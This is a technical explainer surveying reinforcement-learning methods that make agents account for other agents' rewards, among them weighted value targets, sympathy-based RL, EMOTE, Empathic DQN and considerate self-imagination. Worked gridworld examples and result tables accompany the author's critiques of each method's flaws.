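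If a designer knows which tasks other people may attempt but not how much each task is worth to them, F can be the probability that the next task will still be possible. In the group's example, five people may need the key to a mail room. The learning agent can leave it in a nearby room that two of them can enter, another room that four can enter, or a distant common area. It chose the nearby room with a weight of 1, the room open to four people with a weight of 5, and the common area with a weight of 25. Choosing the common area over the room open to four people raises the probability from 0.8 to 1, which justifies 1 extra step at a weight of 5 and 5 extra steps at a weight of 25.

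### Why other people's abilities matter

Krakovna and colleagues' bonus for future tasks, described above, uses the learning agent's own ability to do those tasks. In a 2022 version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with their own in a simulated kitchen, where another agent cooks after the learning agent. Both methods used a weight of 1. The table gives the learning agent's extra steps and the effect on the next cook.

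| Scenario | With the learning agent's abilities | With the next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 1 extra step; no harm | 1 extra step; no harm |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 1 extra step; the next cook cannot cook | 2 extra steps; no harm |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 1 extra step; the next cook loses 1 step | 1 extra step; no harm |
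| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 1 extra step; the next cook saves 2 | 1 extra step; the next cook saves 2 |

In the peanut scenario, an agent without allergies would be content with a wiped counter, so the first method wipes it, but the next cook needs it disinfected. In the salt scenario, the tall learning agent puts the salt on the top shelf, which would suit that agent if it came back. In the first three scenarios, the learning agent with no added term left the next cook unable to finish. The group designed these scenarios to bring out the difference, so they don't show how often it would matter elsewhere.

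### Separate weights for separate people

If the designer can tell the other agents apart, each can have its own weight:

y = r + γ × (sum over all agents i of λᵢVᵢ(s′))

Here Vᵢ is agent i's value, averaged over the designer's guesses about that agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a garden that lies on the shortest route to an exit. Three agents go to the exit one after another, each losing 1 per step. One of them, called Alice in a later paper, owns the garden and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The learning agent gives a weight of 1 to the third agent, Bob.

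The learning agent walks through the garden when its weight on Alice is 0 and goes round when the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which incurs a penalty of 50 and forces Bob to go round too. If the fence prevents one crossing by Bob, it is worth building once 20 times Alice's weight exceeds 50 plus Bob's extra steps, at a weight somewhat above 2.5. A high weight on one person can therefore lead the agent to restrict what another person does. A negative weight would reward the agent for harming someone, a misuse the group warns about.

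Instead of summing the values, the designer can use only the lowest λᵢVᵢ(s′), so that the learning agent looks after whoever is worst off. But when values are positive, a larger weight raises an agent's product and makes that agent less likely to count. Suppose one agent has a value of 10 and a weight of 3, and another has a value of 20 and a weight of 1. The products are 30 and 20, so the target uses the second agent's, although the first agent is worse off and has the larger weight. With negative values the weights work as intended, because −10 × 3 = −30 is lower than −20 × 1 = −20.

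Members of the same group have since applied these formulas to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems fit the differing values of many people. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving larger weights to people with lower expected values, a rule that economists call generalized Gini welfare. They also suggest that members of a subgroup could choose a shared value function by vote. They report no new experiments and say they do not resolve what pluralistic alignment should mean for systems that act.

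A series of decisions can satisfy everyone, which a single decision often cannot. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The paper scores the assistant by counting how many times each friend got a preferred restaurant and multiplying the counts. With two friends and ten dinners, five preferred dinners each gives 5 × 5 = 25, while ten for one friend and none for the other gives 10 × 0 = 0.

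This score depends on who got their way at past dinners, so it doesn't fit into an ordinary value target, which depends on the current transition and not on earlier ones. The learning agent would need a record of those dinners as part of its state. Klassen and colleagues mention an earlier method of theirs with an explicit memory that can handle some scores of this kind.

### Agents that act at the same time

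Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give each agent its own weight in their per-step target for agents that act at the same time:

y = r + (sum over all agents i of λᵢrᵢ) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

Each rᵢ is agent i's expected reward on that transition, averaged over the reward functions it might have. The other agents follow fixed policies, so the learning agent can treat them as part of its environment.

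The group tested this formula in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by the video game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory, for which they need wood, a hammer and the only key. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The second agent follows a fixed set of rules and receives a penalty of 100 if it never gets the key.

| Weight λ | Learning agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the learning agent does |
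|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 1/90 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The learning agent switches policy where two rows have the same weighted sum. For the first two rows,

−24 − 123λ = −25 − 33λ, so λ = 1/90

because returning the key costs the learning agent 1 and saves the second agent 90. For the last two rows,

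−25 − 33λ = −33 − 25λ, so λ = 1

because waiting costs the learning agent 8 and saves the second agent 8. Above a weight of 1, the learning agent gives up its place in the queue and the total stays the same.

The first threshold is low because of the penalty of 100. The second agent's −123 consists of that penalty and −23 for the steps it takes before time runs out. If the penalty were 10, the second agent would score −33 whether or not it got the key back. The learning agent would then leave with the key at any weight below 1.125, the weight at which letting the other agent go first becomes the better choice. Multiplying the other agent's rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a weight is hard to interpret unless the designer knows that both reward functions use comparable units. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer no general solution.

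They also ran a version in which the second agent starts after the first has left, and raised the weight from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. With a small positive weight, the learning agent returned the key. With larger weights, it also carried extra wood to the factory, at a cost of 12, and took the key back to the entrance. The average reward of the two agents then fell, because the learning agent lost more by helping than the other agent gained. This follows from the formula, because with a weight of 1 and no discounting, the best policy maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards, so no other weight can produce a higher sum.

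All these experiments used deterministic gridworlds and stored Q-values in a table. They show which behaviour the formulas reward when learning succeeds, but not whether a deep network would learn that behaviour.

### The incentive never to finish

The robot that stayed in the flower bed put off its penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if γ is 1, all of the learning agent's own rewards are negative, and some policy is certain to reach an end state from any starting state.

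The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy might run forever from some state. Without discounting, an endless run of negative rewards adds up to minus infinity, so the policy's expected value is minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite value, however bad the final state is for others, so the first policy was not optimal.

For the robot in the flower bed, with damage of 25 and γ = 1, delivering the parcel is worth 9 − 25 = −16, while the cost of standing still grows without limit. The reward of 9 violates the second condition, but the conclusion still holds because the robot can collect it only once.

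Deep Q-networks usually train with γ below 1, which limits the total penalty for waiting. At −1 per step, waiting forever is worth −10 with γ = 0.9, so the robot will stand still if the damage exceeds about 21. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth −100 and the threshold rises to about 110. Raising γ makes the problem rarer, but a sufficiently serious harm will still cause it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

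A robot's designer will rarely know a neighbour's reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from the neighbour's behaviour, but more than one reward function always fits. If a person walks from A to B, for example, B may attract them or A may repel them. Doubling all of someone's rewards also leaves their best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone how much an outcome matters to one person compared with another.

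Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this inference into deep Q-learning. Their learning agent sees the other agent's states and actions but not its rewards. First, a network learns to predict the other agent's next action. It gives each action a score, Q̂ₒ(s, a), and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp Q̂ₒ(s, a) / (sum over all actions a′ of exp Q̂ₒ(s, a′))

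Training raises the probabilities of the actions that the other agent took. The method then treats the scores as the other agent's Q-values and rearranges the Bellman equation to obtain a reward:

r̂ = Q̂ₒ(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q̂ₒ(s′, a′)

To generalise from single transitions, the method assigns a weight to each of a few events, such as eating a pellet or taking a step. It adjusts these so that the weights of the events in a transition add up to roughly r̂.

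The scale of these weights is arbitrary, so the method multiplies them all by one factor that makes their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the learning agent's own reward weights. That total is 661 in the group's Pacman game, where the learning agent gets 10 for a pellet, 100 for winning, −500 for being killed, 50 for harming the ghost and −1 for a step in which nothing else happens.

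Finally, the method mixes the two rewards and uses the ordinary target:

r_mix = βr + (1 − β)r̂

y = r_mix + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

The selfishness weight β is 1 for an agent that counts only its own reward and 0 for one that counts only the other's.

### A selfishness weight that depends on the situation

With a constant β, an agent might let itself be killed because another agent would benefit. Senadeera and colleagues therefore recompute β for every action. A second Q-network learns the learning agent's purely selfish values, and the method compares the two agents' prospects in the next state:

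D(s′) = maxₐ′ Q̂ₒ(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q_selfish(s′, a′)

It divides D(s′) by the largest absolute value of D among all the next states that the learning agent could have reached, as predicted by a further network. The result, ρ, should lie between −1 and 1. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−cρ))

where c sets how strongly β reacts. If an action leaves the other agent much better off than the learning agent, ρ is positive and β rises, so the learning agent acts more selfishly. If the other agent comes off worse, β falls. With c = 1, the group's usual choice, β ranges from 0.27 to 0.73.

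In the Pacman game, the learning agent has to eat all the pellets while a ghost hunts it. A power pellet lets the agent harm the ghost for a while. The agents that Senadeera and colleagues trained with this method won more often than selfish agents and harmed the ghost less. The group suggests that they won more often because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. Some constant values of β also gave many wins and little harm, but the group considers the right value hard to pick in advance.

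For moves that harmed the ghost in the smallest maze, the method inferred a reward of −290 for the ghost, and β averaged 0.27. The mixed reward is 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290, or about −198, so the agent is now penalized for harming the ghost. However, any β below 0.85 would have made the mixed reward negative. The penalty is therefore mostly due to the inferred −290, and the changing weight adds little.

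For moves that got Pacman killed, β averaged 0.86. This exceeds 0.73, the formula's maximum when ρ is at most 1, and corresponds to a ρ of about 1.8. Most likely, the network that predicts next states underestimated how bad these moves would be, which made the divisor too small. This error happened to push β in the intended direction.

### An implausible cost of taking a step

The other inferred weights are harder to believe. The ghost chases Pacman 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Nothing in this rule penalizes taking a step, but the inferred weight for it is −257, almost as negative as the weight for being harmed. The weight for killing Pacman, the ghost's only aim, is just 28.

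The way the method learns its scores may explain part of this. Scores of 2 and 0 for two actions give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of −98 and −100. Learning to predict actions therefore does not determine the overall level of the scores, but the inferred rewards depend on that level. Adding k to every score adds k(1 − γ) to every inferred reward. Most moves involve an ordinary step, so much of this error would end up in the step weight. Rescaling the weights cannot remove the error, because it multiplies them all by the same factor.

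The error carries over into the learning agent's target. With β = 0.5, an ordinary step has a mixed reward of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−257) = −129. Being killed, with β = 0.86, has one of about −426, so four ordinary steps are worse than death. In a small maze this gives Pacman an incentive to finish quickly, which might account for some of the extra wins. In a longer game, it could give Pacman an incentive to die early.

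In the group's second test, which was about helping, both agents collect pellets in a gridworld. Only the learning agent can open a door, and it receives a reward of −1 for doing so. In one layout, the other agent starts behind the door and cannot reach any pellets until the door opens. The method inferred a weight of 10.8 for opening the door, and β averaged 0.29. The mixed reward was therefore −0.29 + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4, and the learning agent opened the door while still collecting its own pellets.

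In the other layout, only one of the other agent's pellets lay behind the door. The inferred weight for an open door was −2.3, although an open door could only help. The only incentive to open it was therefore the weight of 3.2 on the other agent's pellets, and the learning agent opened it a little less often. When Senadeera and colleagues raised c, the learning agent opened the door more often in both layouts but completed its own task less often.

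### Reading the other agent's values off one's own

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to fix the scale of the inferred rewards. The method assumes that the other agent's preferences are analogous to the learning agent's, so that for everything one of them values, there is something the other values about as much. For example, one agent may want red pellets as much as the other wants blue ones.

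The method trains a network that takes the other agent's state, s, and outputs an altered version, sₑ, called the empathetic state. A copy of the learning agent's own Q-network then evaluates sₑ, and the method uses the result as the other agent's Q-values for s. The loss for training the first network has two parts:

loss = (1 − δ) × [−log P(a | sₑ)] + δ × |s − sₑ|

Here a is the action the other agent took, and P(a | sₑ) is the probability of a after the method converts the learning agent's Q-values for sₑ into probabilities. The first part is small if the learning agent would do in sₑ what the other agent did in s. The second part adds up the differences between the two states, which keeps the changes small. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts.

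Suppose the other agent walks left towards a blue pellet. A learning agent rewarded only for red pellets would have no reason to go left. If the network recolours the blue pellet red, changing only that square, the learning agent's Q-values favour going left. The rearranged Bellman equation then gives the other agent's rewards as before. The level of the scores is no longer arbitrary, because the Q-network that produces them was trained on real rewards.

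People can also inspect the empathetic states to check what the method has inferred. In the experiments, the network tended to replace the learning agent's pellets with bare floor and give the other agent's pellets the colour of the learning agent's. In a game where a button decides which agent can harm the other, it usually reversed the button's status, so that the same agent kept the advantage.

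Senadeera and colleagues replaced the inference method in their 2022 framework with EMOTE and compared the two methods in four new gridworlds. They tested one version of EMOTE that alters the state square by square and one that alters the whole image. They also ran a comparison with a hand-written rule that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button. Most of the reported margins are between 0.05 and 0.15.

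| Game and measure | Selfish agent | 2022 method | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First helping game: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Second helping game: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| First hostile game: harm to the other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| First hostile game: wins | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
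| Second hostile game: harm to the other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Second hostile game: wins | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In the first hostile game, the 2022 method won less often than the selfish agent and harmed the other agent almost as much. It had again inferred a large penalty for taking a step, and Senadeera and colleagues blame the rescaling. EMOTE reduced the harm and lost fewer wins. In the second hostile game, though, even the better version of EMOTE won far less often than the selfish agent (47% of games against 73%).

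In the second helping game, EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the hand-written rule, which had the correct analogy built in. The door stood behind the button, so the other agent often walked towards both, and EMOTE sometimes turned the button into one of the learning agent's pellets. It may have treated the button as rewarding to the other agent in itself, and this error may have helped it open the door more often.

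EMOTE's lead over other inference methods is less clear. In a game with two other agents, a selfish learning agent took on average 2.38 pellets from one and 1.66 from the other. With EMOTE, it took 1.88 and 1.25 in the square-by-square version and 1.75 and 1.08 in the whole-image version. With relative entropy, an older method, it took 1.90 and 1.26 and won a similar share of games. The margins of error are around 0.3, so the two methods led to barely distinguishable behaviour. EMOTE's inferred rewards were more sensible, since they consistently showed each agent valuing its own pellets, while those from relative entropy did not.

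Senadeera and colleagues describe the inferred reward function as unique, but this assumes that the two agents' preferences are analogous. The method will produce a poor model if the other agent has more complex goals than the learning agent, or if one collects objects while the other explores. Even when two agents' goals and behaviour seem similar, one may have much more to lose. A man going to collect insulin and a robot going to collect a parcel may take the same route at the same speed. EMOTE would give both errands about the same value, so a robot that blocked the man's path would count his delay as if he were late for a parcel.

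## Estimating the cost from the agent's own experience

EMOTE needs a record of the other agent's behaviour to estimate what that agent wants. A simpler method needs no such record. The learning agent already estimates how good each position is for itself, and it applies those estimates to the other agent's position. For example, if falling down the stairs is bad for the robot, it is probably bad for the neighbour too.

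Bussmann and colleagues built Empathic DQN on this idea. They compare it to the fear we feel watching someone on a tightrope, and to the golden rule of treating others as we would want them to treat us.

### Two networks and a swapped state

Of the two networks described earlier, the selfish one is written Q below and the one that mixes both agents' values, the empathic network, is written Q_emp. Only the empathic network decides what the robot does. One round of the algorithm runs like this:

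1. The robot takes the action with the highest Q_emp(s, a) or, with a small probability, a random action.
2. It receives its reward r and observes the next state s′. A hand-written routine finds the closest other agent and builds the swapped state, s′_swap, which is the same scene with the two agents in each other's places.
3. The replay memory stores s, a, r, s′ and s′_swap.
4. For each transition in a random batch, the algorithm computes the selfish target, y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′), and moves Q towards it.
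5. It computes the empathic target and moves Q_emp towards that.
6. At set intervals it copies Q into the target network Q̂.

The empathic target is

y_emp = β [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ] + (1 − β) γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′_swap, a′)

Here β is again the selfishness weight. The empathic network has no target copy of its own, because no target ever uses its values.

The robot that shares a room with a cat earns 1 for every step it survives. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that the robot's next state is worth 80 to it, and that the cat's position would be worth 60. The selfish target is then 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, and the cat's term is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With β = 0.5, the empathic target is 0.5 × 80.2 + 0.5 × 59.4 = 69.8. If the robot injures the cat instead, the room becomes safer, so the robot's next state is worth 95 and its selfish target rises to 95.05. But the cat is gone, and the pseudocode has no separate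 rule for this case, so let the cat's term be 0. The empathic target is then about 47.5, which is less than 69.8, so the robot leaves the cat alone. With these numbers, it would injure the cat at any β above 0.8.

This robot learned from its own injuries how harmful a collision is, without being told that injuring a cat is bad. One network produces both values, so they are in the same units, and the method avoids the rescaling that caused problems when Senadeera and colleagues inferred the ghost's rewards in Pacman.

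### A cat and nine batteries

In the cat experiment, the robot sees a 5-by-5 patch of floor centred on itself. The cat moves at random. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right injures the other. An injury to the robot ends the episode.

Bussmann and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, a replay memory of 500,000 transitions and a target network refreshed every 10,000 steps. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over the first million steps. They compared several values of β with the penalty of −100 described earlier, running each version five times.

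As β fell, the robot injured the cat less often, but it also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. But the less selfish robots eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat. The paper presents these results only as averaged curves, without a table of final values, so it is hard to tell how many steps of survival the robot gave up for each injury it avoided.

The second experiment is about sharing. A robot and a human move around a room with nine batteries, and the human again moves at random. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4. If it takes five and leaves four for the human, it gets 4 and the human gets 3.4, for a total of 7.4.

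The network's input includes the number of batteries that each of them holds. In the swapped state, the robot therefore imagines having the human's few batteries, and one more battery looks valuable. To measure fairness, Bussmann and colleagues defined

equality = 2 × (the smaller total reward) / (the sum of both total rewards)

Equality is 1 when the totals are equal and 0 if one side gets nothing. The five-four split scores 6.8 / 7.4, or about 0.92. The comparison robot was a standard DQN with its reward multiplied by the current equality. This incentive is odd because equality stays at 0 until the human has picked something up, so the robot gets no reward for any battery it takes before then.

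Robots with a lower β collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, while at β = 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human. These results are also curves averaged over five runs. They are encouraging for such a simple method, but in both rooms the robot's action affects the other agent immediately, which matters a great deal.

### The other agent's missing reward

The robot's half of the empathic target contains a reward and a future value, but the other agent's half has only a future value. Bussmann and colleagues don't discuss this omission, but its effect follows from the pseudocode.

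Suppose γ = 0.9 and the human is one step from the last battery, which is worth 1 to them. If the robot lets them take it, the next swapped state contains no batteries and has a value of 0. If the robot blocks them for a step, they are still about to pick up the battery, and their half of the target contains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The target therefore favours blocking the human. If it included the human's reward, letting them pass would be worth 1 and blocking them 0.9, so it would correctly favour letting them pass.

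The estimate misses brief harms for the same reason. If the robot bumps into someone and hurts them but leaves them otherwise as they were, the swapped state has the same estimated value afterwards as before. This omission matters less in the cat experiment, because an injured cat leaves the room for good.

The missing reward can come from the same source as the value. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent train a model, f, to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. The agent then applies f to someone else's transition:

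r̂_other = f(other's observation, other's action, other's next observation)

This is the reward the agent would have received in the other agent's place. If all agents have the same reward function, it is also an estimate of the reward the other agent received.

In one of their games, Escape Room, five agents choose between a lever and a door. Pulling the lever gives an agent a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door (2 × 10 − 3). Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best agents with a reward model reached 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. All agents in this game learn at the same time, using PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. Mohamed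 and colleagues expect that the estimated reward would also work in value-based methods such as deep Q-learning, but they haven't tested this.

### Planning as if it will be selfish later

The empathic target also has the drawback mentioned earlier of valuing the robot's future as if the robot will act selfishly from the next state on. This is again an inference from the pseudocode, not something Bussmann and colleagues report.

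Here is a case where the mistake costs the robot something and helps nobody. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 1. A safe option pays the robot 3 and leaves the other agent with 12. A second option pays nothing yet and leads to a choice. There the robot can harm the other agent, which gives the robot 10 and the other agent 0, or decline, which gives the robot 0 and the other agent 12. At the start, the empathic network learns these values:

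Safe option: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.5

Second option: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11

The robot takes the second option. When it arrives, it compares

Harm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Decline: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6

and declines. It ends up with 0 instead of 3, and the other agent has the same 12 as before. The 11 was never available, because it added the robot's gain from doing harm to the other agent's gain from not being harmed. Q-decomposition with separate maxima fails in much the same way.

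One fix is to let the empathic network choose the next action and use the selfish network only to value that action. The robot's own future under the second option is then 0, the option scores 6, and the robot takes the safe 3. But the selfish network would have to learn the value of the considerate policy, so it would no longer be selfish in the original sense.

It would not help to let the empathic network bootstrap from itself and leave the rest of the target alone, because that would bring back the double counting of the other agent's future. With an estimate of the other agent's reward for a single step, however, the ordinary form of the target works:

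y = βr + (1 − β) r̂_other + γ maxₐ′ Q̂_emp(s′, a′)

where Q̂_emp is a target copy of the empathic network. This has the same structure as the target in the 2022 method of Senadeera and colleagues, whose sympathetic network also bootstraps from its own copy. It includes the other agent's immediate reward, and it values the second option at 6.

### When the other agent wants something else

Senadeera and colleagues say a key limitation of Empathic DQN is its assumption that the other agent has the same value function as the learning agent. When this assumption is wrong, the learning agent can infer a benefit the other doesn't get or miss a harm it suffers. A robot rewarded for sitting on its charger will estimate that the cat benefits from sitting there too. A waterproof robot has never been penalized for getting wet, so it will assign no cost to soaking the cat.

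Bussmann and colleagues knew this. They never claimed that all rewards carry over, only that some kinds do, above all those for physical harm. Their paper suggests several ways to limit the damage:

- The environment could label its rewards, so that the robot projects the pain of a collision onto others but not its liking for chargers.
- The robot could project only negative rewards. They call this the silver rule: don't do to others what you would not want them to do to you.
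- The other agent could signal when something has hurt it badly, and the robot could learn from its mistake.
- The swapped value could serve as a first guess about an unfamiliar kind of agent, until inverse reinforcement learning supplies something better.

The last suggestion seems to me the most useful way to divide the work, since there must be a first guess about harm before there is any behaviour to learn from.

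 A robot that meets its first dog should avoid running it over before it has had time to study the dog.

Swapping places also makes the cat look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, the selfish network values the cat's position by what the robot could achieve from there, acting as well as it can, but the cat wanders at random and may stumble into a danger that the robot would have avoided. Second, the robot has only ever shared a room with a cat that moves at random, so it has learned little about how dangerous a determined robot is.

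Mohamed and colleagues ran one test in which agents had different preferences. In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and in this test two of the agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents that judged the others by their own rewards still cooperated. They produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards, and shared it more evenly. But no version gave more apples to the two agents that valued them more. The test was also mild, because every agent still liked apples, so it doesn't show what happens when the same item rewards one agent and harms another.

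### Finding everyone, and imagining unfamiliar places

To build a swapped state, the robot has to know where the other agent is and what the world looks like from there. Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded this step in both experiments. Their routine worked even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view, which they admit requires omniscience. For realistic settings, they suggest a vision system that detects other agents and a learned model of the world that can move them around.

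Their pseudocode also includes only the closest agent, which creates a loophole. Suppose one person's position is worth 2 and another's is worth 10. The robot can raise the other-regarding half of its target by walking from the first person to the second, without helping either of them. Bussmann and colleagues propose averaging over everyone or taking the lowest value, and either would close this loophole as long as the robot can see everyone.

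Detecting agents is a separate research problem. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) starts with a deep Q-learner that has learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, and uses its networks as a template for an agent. The system then observes a grid where another agent heads for the lower left edge while a decoy moves at random. It tries to explain what it observes as the behavior of something that resembles the template but has different goals. Over five runs, it learned to imitate the purposeful agent and performed almost as well, in effect ignoring the decoy.

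That is a promising start, though it was tested on a small, fully visible grid with one real agent. It would be awkward to combine with Empathic DQN as tested, because the cat and the human in those experiments moved at random, and a detector that looks for purposeful behavior might well classify them as decoys. It could also misclassify an injured or confused person.

An agent with a partial view can misjudge others' future value even when it knows where everyone is. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, the agents estimated each other's immediate rewards as accurately as before. But their estimates of each other's future value became inaccurate, because each agent applied its value network to a window that showed a different part of the map. Agents penalized for being better or worse off than others stopped cooperating. Removing the future value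 partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that saw the true rewards ended their cooperation. Empathic DQN may have the same problem, since it relies on a future value alone and used a much smaller window.

The network outputs a value for any swapped state, but that value is a guess if the robot has never experienced anything similar. For example, a robot that has never fallen into a pond has no basis for estimating how bad it is to be in one. Bussmann and colleagues suggest giving the robot a small bonus for visiting states that resemble the stored swapped ones, so that it gains the missing experience. In the pond example, this would encourage the robot to enter the water, which could damage it.

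The reward model may also become less accurate about rewards the agent no longer receives. In Clean Up, for example, an agent that only cleans stops eating apples. Mohamed and colleagues therefore replay past transitions in which the agent received a reward or a penalty. Large penalties caused a different problem in Commons Harvest, another of their games. A hit from a beam carries a penalty of 50, while an apple gives a reward of 1, and the penalty dominated what the reward model learned. In this game, their agents fell furthest behind those with access to the true rewards.

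### Valuing a position under random rewards

An agent can account for different preferences without guessing them by estimating how good a position would be for someone who might want almost anything. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that generates 30 reward functions, each of which assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of state and action. The agent learns a separate set of Q-values, Qᵢ, for each reward function. It updates all 30 sets from its real movements, so it doesn't need 30 separate training runs.

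This works for a trapped person because people are more likely to get what they want, whatever it is, if they can move. The effect is easiest to see if each square, rather than each pair of state and action, carries a random reward. Someone stuck on one square gets 0.5 per step on average, while someone who can reach nine squares and stay on the best one gets 0.9. With γ = 0.99, an endless stay is worth 50 to the trapped person and nearly 90 to the free one.

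Tong and colleagues use the Qᵢ in two ways. Both compare the agent's action a with doing nothing, written ∅, and average over the N random reward functions:

side-effect penalty = (1/N) × sum over i of | min[ 0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) ] |

empathy bonus = (1/N) × sum over i of [ Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅) ]

The penalty closely follows attainable utility preservation, an earlier method for limiting side effects. It measures how much the action reduces the agent's own prospects. The bonus measures how the learning agent's action a affects the other agent's prospects, where s_other is the state as seen from the other agent's position. The paper's explanation makes this clear, although the bonus formula, read literally, has the other agent perform a.

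The two formulas treat gains differently. Suppose there are three reward functions and an action changes the values by −4, +6 and −2. The side-effect penalty counts only the losses, so it is (4 + 2) / 3 = 2. The bonus for effects on another agent counts both gains and losses, which cancel out here, so it is 0.

The agent then learns from a combined reward:

r_total = [ r − μ × penalty + λ × bonus ] / [ (μ + λ) / 2 ]

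where μ is the weight on side effects and λ the weight on the other agent (α and β in the paper). The divisor only rescales the total and doesn't change which policy is best. An ordinary DQN learns from r_total and bootstraps from its own target copy, so the agent doesn't plan as if it will be selfish later. A rescue also earns its bonus just once, on the step when it happens, because on every later step doing nothing would leave the person equally free.

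The method measures freedom of action rather than welfare. It assigns no cost to a shove that hurts but leaves someone free to go anywhere, because random rewards don't distinguish pain from comfort. It would also count a child who has climbed into a barrel to hide as trapped. The method assumes that the other agent can do what the learning agent can do, which was the weakness of the future-task bonus in the kitchen experiments.

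### Six rooms with vats

Tong and colleagues based their test of the method on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their gridworld is 7 by 5 squares. The agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 for each step. It can move, wait, or smash every vat next to it in a single action. If it walks into an intact vat, it stays there until the episode ends. Tong and colleagues included this rule so that the agent could learn from its own experience what it is like to be trapped. The task reward has no term for people or broken vats.

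The experiments use six rooms. Two contain only empty vats, and the other four also have a vat with a person stuck inside. Agents were trained with the task reward alone, with each of the two extra terms added separately, and with both added. In each table cell, the first number is the share of vats still intact at the end and the second is the share of people rescued, averaged over the last 100 training episodes.

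| Room | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no person | 0.038 / – | 0.995 / – | 0.007 / – | 0.992 / – |
| Basic, with person | 0.013 / 0.987 | 0.997 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.002 / 0.998 |
| Person off to the side | 1.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.002 / 0.998 | 0.002 / 0.998 |
| C-shaped, no person | 0.499 / – | 0.666 / – | 0.497 / – | 0.666 / – |
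| C-shaped, with person | 0.502 / 0.003 | 0.733 / 0.002 | 0.498 / 0.998 | 0.502 / 0.995 |
| Smash and detour | 0.973 / 0.035 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.561 / 1.000 | 0.519 / 0.997 |

A high rescue rate is evidence that the added term is working only if the rescue leaves the agent worse off. In the second row, an agent that pursued only the goal rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat stood on its shortest route and it smashed its way through. In the third row, the person is off to the side, and a rescue takes extra steps that bring the agent nothing. The selfish agent's rescue rate drops to 0.0%, while the rate with both terms is 99.8%.

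With only the side-effect penalty, the agent left people in the vats almost every time, because it tried to change as little as possible and those people were already trapped. With only the empathy bonus, the agent rescued nearly everyone, but the bonus did not protect vats in rooms without people. In the rooms with people, adding the penalty to the bonus made little difference, and in the last room slightly fewer vats stayed intact (0.519 with the penalty, 0.561 without it).

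The agent did less well in the C-shaped room without a person than the paper's summary suggests. Tong and colleagues count it as avoiding side effects in all six rooms, and it smashes no vats on the route they show for this one. Yet on average only 0.666 of the vats survived. The other figures suggest that the room has two vats. If so, this average would result if the agent spared both vats in two of six runs and smashed one in each of the other four.

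### Why Empathic DQN would not make a detour

Tong and colleagues also trained Empathic DQN in these rooms. It did quite well in the basic and C-shaped rooms with a person, where the occupied vat is close to the shortest route, but poorly in the two rooms where a rescue requires a detour. They conclude that its empathy is not strong enough.

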